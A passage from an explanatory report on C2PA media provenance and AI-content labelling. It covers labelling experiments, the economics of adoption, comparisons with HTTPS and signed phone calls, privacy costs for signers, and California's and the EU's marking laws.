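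Labelling only large edits would not solve this, because an edit's size is a poor guide to its importance. Erasing a gun from someone's hand changes far fewer pixels than brightening a grey sky. A C2PA manifest can list the individual edits, but a single label omits them.

Stronger wording has the same problem. Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which "manipulated" and "false" had more effect than labels that only described how the content was made. But earlier research reviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people also take "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. The words that work best against forgeries are therefore also the most unfair to honest photographers, and a provenance record alone can't justify using them.

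### Whether people notice and understand labels

People miss some labels even in a laboratory. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people reading news articles with AI disclosures. Six said they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session. The participants came from a research campus and knew a lot about AI, so ordinary users scrolling on a phone would probably miss more.

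Frequent labels may also lose their effect. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) compares AI labels to repeated, identical warnings, which people quickly learn to ignore. The comparison is an analogy rather than a test of AI labels, but it gives platforms another reason not to put the same label on every retouched photo.

People who notice a label may misunderstand it. *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 202 people in the UK and the US. One group saw no labels, one saw a simplified C2PA label, and two saw a letter grade for the image, one in colour and the other in black and white. Among those who saw labels, 44% thought the label rated the trustworthiness of the article, although it referred only to the image.

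The C2PA label was the hardest of the three to understand, and people who saw it often overestimated how well they had understood it. Only 4% of them clicked for an explanation, compared with 2% and 6% in the other two groups. All three labels significantly raised trust in the article but not in the image, so they seem to have worked as a general seal of approval.

The 44% probably understates the confusion about C2PA, because the researchers also accepted "how trustworthy the image is" as a correct reading. That reading is reasonable for a letter grade but not for a C2PA record. Promotion may add to the confusion. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that some C2PA advocates have overstated what the technology does, which could lead the public to trust its signals too much.

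### Complete and broken records

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) reports the first experiment to put C2PA-style records into a social media feed. The researchers showed 595 people in the US and the UK a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated how far they agreed with a claim about each item on a five-point scale, then rated the claims again with an icon that opened each item's history.

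Two of the items were composites of several pictures, and the claims about them were false. Seeing the history lowered agreement with these claims by 0.8 to 0.9 points, so it helped people recognise the deception. When the claim was true and the record complete, agreement rose by 0.2 points in feeds where some other records had problems, but did not change significantly in feeds where every record was complete.

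Feng and colleagues marked some records as "incomplete", meaning that someone had edited the item in a program without C2PA support, and others as "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with the history. For items with true claims, an incomplete record lowered agreement by 0.45 points and an invalid one by 1.24. An invalid record reduced belief in honest items more than an accurate history reduced belief in the composites.

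The experiment used few items, and the result for honest items with incomplete records comes from a single news article. But other participants who saw the same article with a complete record did not lose as much trust in it, so the warning was probably responsible. Ordinary recompression can break a record, so a platform that labeled every broken record "invalid" would discredit many genuine photos.

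Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, ran a much larger experiment with 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each person saw six previews of news articles, half from an outlet with high public trust and half from one with low trust. The photos came with one of three amounts of provenance information or with none. Compared with no information, average ratings on a seven-point scale rose as follows:

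| Shown with the photo | Trust in the news source | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the photo's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Description, source, date and place | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details, including edits and verification | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The logo alone had little effect, and in the US it did not raise trust in the source. The fuller versions appeared directly under the photo, so viewers could read them without clicking. On a platform that shows only an icon, few viewers click it, so most will see something close to the logo-only version.

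The experiment shows that provenance information can increase trust, but not that it helps people tell real photos from fake ones. All the photos were real, so participants had no fakes to reject. The researchers also filled in some missing details themselves and used standard placeholder text for the edits. Participants could not check any of this, but their trust still rose. A false record with the same amount of detail would probably have raised trust just as much.

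### How AI labels affect posts without them

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake, believing false claims and rejecting true ones. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU a set of 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image. The claims were true or false and the images AI-generated or human-made, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, one saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

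The researchers' statistical model implies roughly these changes in the odds of judging a post correctly when labels were in use:

| Post | Change in the odds of a correct judgement |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | Up about 25% |
| True claim with an AI image | Down about 20% |
| False claim with a human-made image | Down about 15% |
| True claim with a human-made image | No clear change |

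The labels worked as intended only for false claims with AI images, and the benefit was modest. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these posts when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as a sign that it was true. An old photo with a false caption therefore became more convincing when other posts had AI labels.

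To measure overall judgement, the researchers used a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical the participants were, a score of 0.47 means believing roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and a score of 0.41 means believing roughly 40% and 25%. The labels slightly worsened people's judgement overall, though the result was only just statistically significant.

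The balance would differ on a real platform. The researchers used equal numbers of all four kinds of post and had to write new captions to get enough AI images paired with true claims. If most realistic AI images in a feed accompany false claims, labels would do more good than the overall score suggests. But platforms miss many AI images, and participants were more likely to believe a false claim when its AI image lacked a label.

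Evidence from text is more reassuring. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults, in which an AI label made an article seem less accurate but did not increase distrust more generally. Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with headlines that also found no effect on unlabelled items, and suggest that people may respond differently to false information in pictures.

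About 76% of participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. But 67% of the group whose labels were all correct wrongly thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled.

### True records that make real photos look fake

Someone can exploit this reliance on labels without forging anything. Microsoft's researchers call attacks that make real media look synthetic, or synthetic media look real, "reversal" attacks. In one of their scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photo. The tool signs an accurate record that AI changed part of the picture. A website then reduces this to a notice that the picture is AI-generated or modified, and viewers dismiss a real event as fake.

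Every statement in that record is true, so better cryptography would not help. Meta's label had a similar effect on lightly edited photos, even though no attacker was involved. Some photo apps also apply AI touch-ups automatically, so photographers may not know their pictures will get such a record. The researchers point to reports, including one from January 2026 about Iran, that people already use the results of AI detection tools to dismiss authentic footage.

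The researchers' remedy is to show viewers where the edit is, along with a thumbnail of the original. If someone used AI to remove a speck of dust from the sky in the flood picture, viewers would see a small marked area in the sky and an original with the same water in the street, and could decide for themselves that the edit did not matter.

This should work well for a fact-checker who examines the picture closely. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell minor touch-ups from edits that change a picture's meaning, so they leave that judgment to the viewer. They also accept that the full details may not fit in a feed, and suggest that platforms let users download the record or open it in another tool. But if only a few per cent of people click on a label, most will never see the marked area. Someone who wants to discredit the photo can also share a screenshot of the short label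 without the explanation.

### Authentic footage without a record

Human rights groups worry about genuine footage that has no provenance record. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) asked what would happen if authenticity checkmarks failed, and what would happen if they worked too well. Viewers who came to expect a checkmark might disbelieve everything without one. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argues that a significant share of online content will never have traceable provenance, even if the standards are widely adopted. Some people who film abuses will also avoid signing because of the privacy risks described earlier.

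Grassroots organisations in Latin America, Africa, the US and South-East Asia told WITNESS that doubts about online media were already making it harder to use their footage to seek justice, according to Just Security's *Truth Trust and AI Justice and Accountability*. The people they accuse could simply call any clip fake, leaving the organisations to prove that each one is real.

The experiments so far offer little direct evidence on whether labelling authentic pictures makes people doubt unlabelled ones. AI labels made some unlabelled pictures more believable, but labels on authentic pictures could have the opposite effect. Forstner and colleagues showed people sets of four articles, two of them labelled, and the labels did not significantly affect which articles people chose. That is mildly reassuring, although choosing an article to read is different from believing footage of a crime.

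The danger should grow as signing spreads, and it could fall mainly on people without suitable devices. In the earlier example, only 5% of genuine photos lacked a record, so a missing record multiplied the odds of a fake by 20. But if 80% of genuine footage from activists in a poor region lacks a record, the correct factor for their clips is only 1.25. A viewer who applied the factor of 20 to an activist's clip would overstate the evidence against it sixteenfold.

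Microsoft's researchers also expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned media as records become common. They suggest that validators might then tell the public when they cannot establish a file's provenance, so that people look for other evidence of, for example, atrocities filmed by citizens. This would help only if viewers took the message to mean that the provenance is unknown. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the word "incomplete" alone made people doubt an accurate news story.

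## Who pays for provenance and who benefits

Camera makers, newsrooms, AI companies and platforms all have to spend money before a viewer sees a provenance record. Viewers get most of the benefit and rarely pay for it. Each company's spending also achieves little until the others spend too, which is a large part of why a standard with so many backers has spread so slowly.

### Half-adoption at every step

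Here is an invented example. Creators sign half of all pictures. Half of those records survive editing and uploading, and platforms show half of the records that survive. The share of pictures on which a viewer sees a record is then

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

Everyone has done half of the job, and seven out of eight pictures still appear without a record.

If creators then signed every picture and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 25%. If the other two steps each worked 90% of the time, signing every picture would raise the share from about 40% to 81%, a gain more than three times as large.

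The share of viewers who see a provenance record affects whether photographers sign their work. Suppose signing would be worth $8 a month to a photographer if every viewer saw the record, and it takes $4 worth of effort. If only a quarter of viewers see the record, signing is worth $2 and the photographer doesn't bother. If 81% see it, it's worth about $6.50 and the photographer signs. Adoption can therefore stay low even when everyone would be better off if it were high.

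The one-in-eight figure assumes the three steps are independent. If the same half of all pictures gets through every step, for example because one organisation controls the camera, the software and the display, viewers see a record on half of them. Provenance can therefore achieve more when it is fully adopted in a small area than when it is partially adopted everywhere.

### Camera makers and photographers

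C2PA's specification is open, so a camera maker mainly pays for engineering and upkeep. It has to store keys securely in the camera and run a certificate service for years. Protecting signers' privacy adds to the cost. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, notes that Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photo, which puts an extra burden on the infrastructure. If a million owners each took ten photos a day, Google would have to supply ten million certificates a day.

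In return, the camera maker gets a selling point, mostly for news photographers, and only if their editors want signed pictures. PetaPixel spoke to every camera manufacturer over the year to mid-2025 and found that many were waiting for news publications to adopt the system, while the publications were waiting for more cameras to support it.

A company can also benefit from waiting. Nikon launched its service earlier than some of its rivals and had to suspend it. A company that launches later can learn from that suspension without going through one itself.

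Photographers pay in time and sometimes in privacy. They hope to get credit for their work and evidence in case someone calls a picture fake. A signed record can also state how AI companies may use the picture. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, describe an extension that lets creators allow, forbid or restrict four uses:

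- extracting patterns from the picture by data mining
- giving it to a finished AI model as input
- training a model that generates content
- training other models, such as ones that recognise objects

Researchers have also built a prototype that reads a creator's digital wallet details from the record and pays the creator for the use of pictures in training. Both ideas work only if the record reaches the AI company and the company respects it. A photographer whose pictures spread mainly through social platforms cannot rely on either condition being met.

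### Newsrooms

A newsroom has to connect its cameras, editing software, archive and website, and put its name in the provenance record in a form others can verify. Signing all images and videos also has privacy implications for newsrooms that want to keep their journalists' identities secret (Paquin, 2025).

The main benefit is protection against impostors. If someone puts a broadcaster's logo on a fake clip, a signed original helps the broadcaster show what it really published. This works best if the audience already expects the broadcaster's clips to carry a record, but most of the audience may see them on platforms that remove it. Even where the record survives, a logo alone would hardly raise readers' trust, judging by Trattner and colleagues' experiment.

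Some benefits of provenance records don't depend on platforms showing them to viewers. The US broadcaster Sinclair built a prototype that added C2PA records throughout its production system. According to Kaye and Dixon, an engineer on the project suggested that one advantage was having the data in the file for later use. A broadcaster could use such records to find out where archive footage came from. The Content Authenticity Initiative makes a similar case to companies with large production workflows, promising help with copyright, brand protection and disclosure. These internal uses could support adoption in the years before the public sees many provenance records.

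### AI companies

Signing costs AI companies little. Their bigger worry is that customers may not want a mark on their work.

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced an invisible watermark in Claude's text to comply with EU law. Pearl (2026) reports in *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* that many people on X said they had cancelled their subscriptions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, puts the number of such posts in the dozens. One customer, who works in public policy and had a plan costing at least $100 a month, worried that the mark would appear even if Claude had only translated the text or checked its spelling. He was switching to competing products, including Grok.

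Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased. Dozens of posts are very few for a company that had 300,000 business customers a year earlier, so the commercial damage was probably small. But the customers who complained objected to a lasting mark that might show up in work for clients. They have less reason to object to a manifest that anyone can strip. Customers may therefore most dislike the marks that are most useful to viewers.

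Techdirt argues that marking AI text most burdens the people who use the tools properly. An honest translator who stays with Claude has to explain the watermark to clients, while someone who wants to deceive can look for a tool that doesn't add one.

Marking its output helps an AI company comply with the law and check whether its own tool made a notorious fake. But customers who dislike the marks can leave for a competitor that doesn't add them, so AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone over a voluntary promise.

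### Platforms

Platforms pay for software that reads records, for certificates and keys if they sign their own copies, and for handling complaints about labels. Storage is probably a minor cost. If a record takes up 50 kilobytes, mostly for thumbnails, a billion records would need 50 terabytes, or about $1,000 a month at a cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte.

Sending the records to viewers would cost more. A 50-kilobyte record adds 25% to the data sent each time someone views a 200-kilobyte picture. A platform could avoid this by keeping the record on a server and sending it only on request. Kaye and Dixon note that Adobe already stores records in its cloud, partly to reduce file sizes.

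The platforms' commercial motives probably matter more than these costs. A platform gets most of its benefit from reading the record, which lets it label AI content, filter spam and meet legal duties. Keeping the record in the file mainly helps people who see the picture somewhere else, often on a competing platform. This may explain why platforms commonly read the record and then discard it, and why TikTok chose a watermark that only TikTok can read.

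Showing the record can even hurt a platform. AI labels make posts seem less accurate, and Google, Meta and TikTok all offer AI tools and want people to enjoy what those tools make. Labels can also annoy photographers, as Meta's did. A platform gains little from displaying a camera's signature on a genuine photo, except perhaps a reputation for reliable news. That reputation depends on many photographers signing their pictures, but when a platform starts early, hardly any pictures have a record to display.

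### Viewers, insurers and others who rely on pictures

Viewers spend a little time checking a picture, and may give away some privacy when they upload it to a verification site. They benefit if they avoid being deceived, and so do other people, because a viewer who recognises a fake doesn't pass it on. But viewers don't pay the camera maker or the newspaper for this protection. They might reward a platform by spending more time on it, though few people are likely to choose a platform for its provenance records.

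An insurer that pays out on the basis of a photo is a relying party, meaning someone who acts on a record, and it loses money directly if the photo is fake. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues that organisations should use only verifiable pictures when AI systems help to decide matters such as car insurance claims. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells this technology, so the argument also promotes the company's product. It is still economically sound, because an insurer can compare the price of signed photos with its losses from fraud.

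An insurer can also avoid the one-in-eight problem by requiring claimants to take photos in a particular app, receiving the files directly and checking them with its own software. It then controls all three steps, and no social platform handles the photos before they reach the person deciding the claim. Signed provenance may therefore become routine in closed systems like this while remaining rare in public feeds.

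### The cost in privacy

For some creators, a name is the most valuable part of the record, but for others being named is dangerous. Kaye and Dixon quote an engineer at the image-management company Cloudinary who considers an organisation's identity and reputation among its most powerful tools. An election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata", because a record can identify a phone and its owner.

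C2PA responds that identity is optional. Version 2.0 removed named people from the core standard, and a month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, met to develop the extension for creators who want to be named. C2PA also tells makers to explain what data their products collect, and to get the creator's consent first.

With the extension, a photographer's name can get into a file as follows:

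1. The photographer proves who they are to a social media site or an identity-checking company, perhaps with a driving licence.
2. An intermediary called an identity claims aggregator collects and verifies these proofs.
3. When the photographer exports a picture, the aggregator issues a dated credential for that one file.
4. The software puts the credential into the manifest.

Viewers learn only the identity details attached to the pictures they see, but an aggregator could compile a dated list of everything the photographer has signed with those details attached.

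Users may not have a real choice about a feature that the standard makes optional. In WITNESS's scenario of the documentary filmmaker, the software adds the user's account details to every exported file by default. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes the detail that the filmmaker could have turned this off, but only in an advanced settings panel they had never opened. The same WITNESS report warns that, without any change to the standard, a government could make journalists register before they publish signed content.

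According to C2PA's own study of possible harms, which Kaye and Dixon cite, governments could issue signing certificates to all citizens and use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told Kaye and Dixon that anyone who wants to mandate how the standard is used can do so. He said C2PA recommends that laws require provenance in general without specifying how.

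Kaye and Dixon conclude that C2PA can make strong suggestions about privacy but can't enforce them. They did not review C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, the month they finished their research. The programme gives C2PA some power over makers, who want their products on its list. But C2PA describes the conditions for listing as following the specification and meeting security requirements, and a product with a badly chosen privacy default could satisfy both.

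Better cryptography could hide the signer while keeping the signature useful. Paquin explains that the authority issuing the standard's ordinary certificates can always recognise them. (Google says it has designed around this for the Pixel, but that protection depends on how Google runs its service.) Paquin built prototypes of two alternatives. In one, a news agency gives a photographer a credential, which the photographer uses to create a proof showing only that the signer belongs to the agency. Even the agency can't tell which member signed. In the other, the photographer signs normally, and software then replaces the certificate with a mathematical proof that a valid one exists. Existing validators can't read either kind of record, so this protection also depends on other companies upgrading their software.

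Paquin warns that privacy risks could slow adoption. Some of the people whose footage most needs supporting evidence are also those in most danger, so they have good reason not to sign it. WITNESS still backs the technology. According to its *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos spoke at the launch of WITNESS's report in July 2026 and called for systems that both authenticate content and protect its creators.

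### Four other explanations

Several critics blame a lack of will. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded a company that detects deepfakes, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Sam Gregory of WITNESS said technology executives were not taking the problem seriously. Instagram's rapid improvement during 2026 supports this view, because it suggests the work had been feasible all along. But will depends partly on incentives, and a company gives low priority to work that mostly benefits other people.

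A second explanation is technical difficulty, as in RAND's objection that C2PA needs every step to follow the standard. Michael Lampe of OpenAI told Kaye and Dixon that the removal of metadata was the "key blocker" to making systems work together. Cloudflare has shown that a company can resize pictures and still keep their records, so this obstacle can be overcome. Broadcasters have a harder problem, because some of their equipment and signals can't carry records. A weaker form of RAND's objection also holds, because one unwilling company can break the chain even if each step is feasible for a willing one.

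Demand may also be weak. The experiments suggest that few people click on labels, even if most say they want them. Saying yes to a free feature doesn't show that anyone would pay for it or leave a platform that lacks it. The Content Authenticity Initiative writes that creators and consumers are beginning to expect transparency, but gives no figures. The clearest demand comes from organisations that lose money when they accept a fake.

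Some people also distrust an industry-run standard. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* describes C2PA as a coalition made up mainly of technology and news media companies, and recommends a role for civil society and continued oversight after a standard is published. C2PA has an 11-member steering committee. It wrote in 2025 that it had not requested any independent reviews of its specifications, though outsiders had carried out several. As of July 2025, according to Kaye and Dixon, C2PA had published very little about who managed its trust list. Golaszewski and colleagues later gave technical reasons for election offices and courts to be wary.

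Distrust can explain why such offices hold back or why an activist refuses to sign, but not why Google, Meta and TikTok lost records made to a standard they help govern. The best explanation seems to be that the platforms themselves gain little from keeping and showing records. Broadcasters have more of a technical problem, and camera makers seem to be waiting for everyone else.

### How HTTPS spread

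Website owners once had little reason to adopt HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a website and a browser. HTTPS requires a certificate, which owners usually had to buy and install by hand. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering free, automated certificates to the public. By its account, fewer than 40% of page loads used HTTPS then. The share reached 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020.

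Google's Chrome browser began marking every unencrypted page "Not secure" in July 2018. The share of pages that were encrypted had already risen by about 18 percentage points before then, so this warning can't explain all of the growth. Free certificates probably helped a great deal, along with Google's earlier warnings on pages that asked for passwords and the slight preference it gave encrypted sites in search results.

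Paquin imagines a similar shift for media, with platforms giving priority to files that have a verified origin. But browsers already supported HTTPS, so a site that switched was immediately protected for nearly all its visitors. Provenance lacks this advantage because it depends on a chain of editing programs and platforms upgrading first.

Free certificates are also harder to offer for provenance than for websites. Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. A C2PA certificate is supposed to show that a product signs reliably, which requires evidence about the product. Google has automated the check for its own phones, but a small software maker has to go through C2PA's programme or sign with a certificate that validators don't trust.

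The browser warning for unencrypted websites would be harder still to copy for photos. A website's owner can add encryption, but a photo may lack a record because a platform removed it, and the photographer can do nothing about that. So few genuine photos have a record that a browser would warn about almost all of them.

The Content Credentials icon has the same problem as the padlock icon for HTTPS. Many people took the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy, although a fraudulent site can have a valid certificate. Google replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023 after finding that only 11% of participants in a study understood exactly what it meant.

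### Signed phone calls

US law requires phone companies to use a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN, which is meant to stop callers from displaying a false number. The caller's phone company signs the call with an attestation, a statement of what it knows about the call. The highest level means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The middle level means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. The lowest shows little more than where the call entered the network.

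Congress passed the law behind the system in 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. In 2024, TransNexus, a telecoms software company that publishes regular counts, found signatures on only about 40% of calls between phone companies. Many calls pass through older equipment that can't carry a signature, so the next company receives them unsigned. The legal duty to sign did not prevent this loss, which is the phone network's equivalent of stripping provenance data from a media file.

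A call with a valid signature can still be unwanted or dishonest. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The displayed number belonged to someone who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom, the company that put them on the network, had signed them with the highest level of attestation without checking them as it should have, the same failure as with Nikon's camera. It later agreed to pay the FCC $1 million.

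The evidence on whether signing has reduced unwanted calls is mixed. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, though these totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period. Signing may have contributed to the fall, because it helps investigators trace calls, but the authorities also acted against companies that let illegal calls through.

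### Which levers media provenance has

The three systems compare as follows:

| | HTTPS | Signed US phone calls | Media provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a certificate | Free and automatic | Phone companies pay approved authorities | Automatic for some phones and AI tools, otherwise only through a vetted product |
| What happens without a signature | Browsers warn visitors | Some phone companies treat the call with suspicion | Usually nothing |
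| Who else has to cooperate | Mainly the site's own host | Every phone company on the route | Every editing program, publishing system and platform |
| Legal duty | Mostly none | National, since 2021 | Mainly for AI content, in some places |
| What a valid signature leaves open | Whether the site is honest | Whether the caller is honest | Whether the content is true |

Signed media is more like a signed phone call than a website, because intermediaries can lose the signature. A duty to sign media would probably have the same weakness as the American duty to sign calls unless it also covered the companies that pass files on. Phone regulators can identify and penalise the companies that carry calls, but a picture can pass through a messaging app, a screenshot and a foreign website, which may not all fall under the same law.

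But a few companies control the software most people use, which helped HTTPS spread and could help provenance too. Google makes a phone, a browser and a video platform, and Meta runs several of the largest social networks. If such a company signed media by default, kept the provenance records in its own services and displayed them, it could cover every step for a large group of users. Google has come closest, since Pixel phones sign photos and Google Photos can show their history.

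Large buyers can also push suppliers to support provenance. A broadcaster can refuse to buy editing software that drops provenance records, and an insurer can refuse unsigned photos of a damaged car. Neither has to persuade the public to care, and the supplier that does the work of supporting provenance gets paid for it.

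## What the law now requires

Rules on marking AI output began to apply in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026. California's law goes further than the EU's because, from January 2027, it bars large platforms from knowingly removing provenance records. But neither law requires newspapers' publishing systems or delivery networks to keep these records, and neither seems to have led to a penalty by early December.

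### AI companies in California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it three times since. The first version to take effect covered companies whose publicly accessible generator had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) lists their duties. Each company had to mark the images, video and audio its generator made with a "latent disclosure", which software can read but people don't notice. It also had to offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for checking whether its system had made a file. The act does not cover text.

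That version lasted less than two months. SB 1000, an amendment by Senator Josh Becker, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The full text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, made these changes:

| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Anyone whose generator is publicly accessible in California |
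| Visible label | Companies must offer one | No requirement |
| Hidden disclosure | Names of the company and system, version, time and date, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| Checking tool | Companies must provide one | Companies can send users to a suitable third-party tool instead |
| Small edits | No list of exemptions | A list of "minor modifications" needs no disclosure |

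Without the threshold, a student who publishes a small image generator has the same duties as Google. This partly addresses the problem of people who want to deceive choosing an obscure tool that leaves no mark. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download also must not knowingly offer ones that don't add the disclosure. But the maker and the website may both be abroad, and people who run a model on their own computer can often change how it works.

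Becker dropped the visible label because, he argued, such labels imply that everything without one is authentic. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues described earlier supports him, since AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise supported the bill, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. Little was probably lost, because the old law let users decide whether to add the label, and someone planning to deceive would have left it off.

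The list of minor modifications includes cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to colour. An AI tool could therefore crop a person out of the flood picture without adding a disclosure, but would have to add one after removing a speck of dust. A fixed list is easy for companies to apply, but it doesn't reflect how much an edit changes a picture's meaning.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a new violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but private citizens cannot. If a court counted only days, a company that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a large AI company. The law doesn't make clear whether each unmarked image also counts as a violation, in which case the total could be enormous.

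A company that licenses its generator to others must also act if it learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies. It then has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The law does not require companies to look for such changes, and because the duty begins only when they learn of one, they have a reason not to look.

### Platforms and cameras in California

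California's platform rules start on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines the platforms covered as social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines, and messaging services that let a user reach more than 100 others at once. The definition includes only services that had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months.

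AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, rewrote the platforms' duties. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must:

- detect provenance data in the content it distributes, or associated with it
- show viewers whether the data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered with AI or captured by a device such as a camera
- name the AI system or device, and let users inspect the data
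- refrain from knowingly stripping the data or its signatures from uploads, posts and downloads, as far as this is technically feasible

The new rules could help genuine photos considerably. Platforms that look only for signs of AI currently discard the camera's signature on the flood picture. Under the rules, they would have to tell viewers that a camera took it, provided the record was still in the file when someone uploaded it. The rules do not require platforms to keep or show personal information, so a platform could remove the filmmaker's name and email address in WITNESS's scenario and still comply.

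The law bans platforms from stripping provenance data but does not require them to sign a new manifest for each copy they recompress. A platform could apparently comply by leaving the old manifest in the recompressed copy, even though its hash would no longer match the file. That could be worse for the photographer than losing the manifest, because people in Feng and colleagues' experiment were much less likely to believe a true claim when its provenance record was marked "invalid".

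AB 2713 also changed how users can get a picture's provenance record. Under the 2025 version, a platform could offer a download of the picture with the record attached. It can now offer the record separately, in a format that people can't easily attach to an unrelated picture.

The duties for cameras, phones and voice recorders apply to devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. Manufacturers must by default include a hidden disclosure that gives the maker, the model and version, and the time and date, and they must give users a choice about it. The owner of a Nikon Z6III would have had to register and apply for a certificate, so a default could greatly increase the share of photos that carry a record. But people keep cameras for years, and the law doesn't apply to the ones they already own.

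The camera rules do not mention a signature either. Ordinary photo metadata already includes the maker, the model and the time, so a manufacturer might argue that it complies without signing anything. Apple's Reference mode gives strong evidence that a photo is real, but it may not comply, because it is off by default and the law refers to widely adopted specifications from a standards body, and Apple's own system is not one of these.

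### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Unlike California's act, Article 50 covers text.

Organisations that use the generators, called deployers in the act, have a separate duty. They must disclose deepfakes to the people who see them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so an individual who posts a deepfake as a joke has no duty to label it under this article.

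Most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU gave generators already on the market before then until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) notes that this was the only duty the EU postponed. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, with the higher figure as the limit for large companies. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, far more than California could collect through daily penalties.

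Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve or display marks. The EU's Digital Services Act lists deepfake labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks, but this is much looser than California's ban on stripping provenance data.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but doesn't specify a method. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the details. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

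Signatories promise to put at least two marks in images, audio, video and text documents such as PDFs. The first is metadata with a digital signature and a time-stamp, and the second is an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Fingerprints and logs of past output are optional, and companies can't rely on them alone.

The signed metadata only has to record that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code encourages companies to add the system's name and the time, and California requires both. But California does not require a signature or a second mark, so a company that operates in both places has to combine the two sets of rules.

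If someone gives a signatory's AI tool a photo that already has metadata marks, the code also requires the company to make its best efforts to keep them in the output. A photographer who uses AI to remove a stranger from a camera-signed picture should still have the camera's record. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing marks, and must not offer tools designed to remove them.

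The code encourages signatories to preserve AI marks on platforms but does not require it, even though this is the weakest step in the chain. Google and Meta both signed the code and run platforms themselves, so they could have accepted a firm commitment to preserve the marks on YouTube, Instagram and Facebook.

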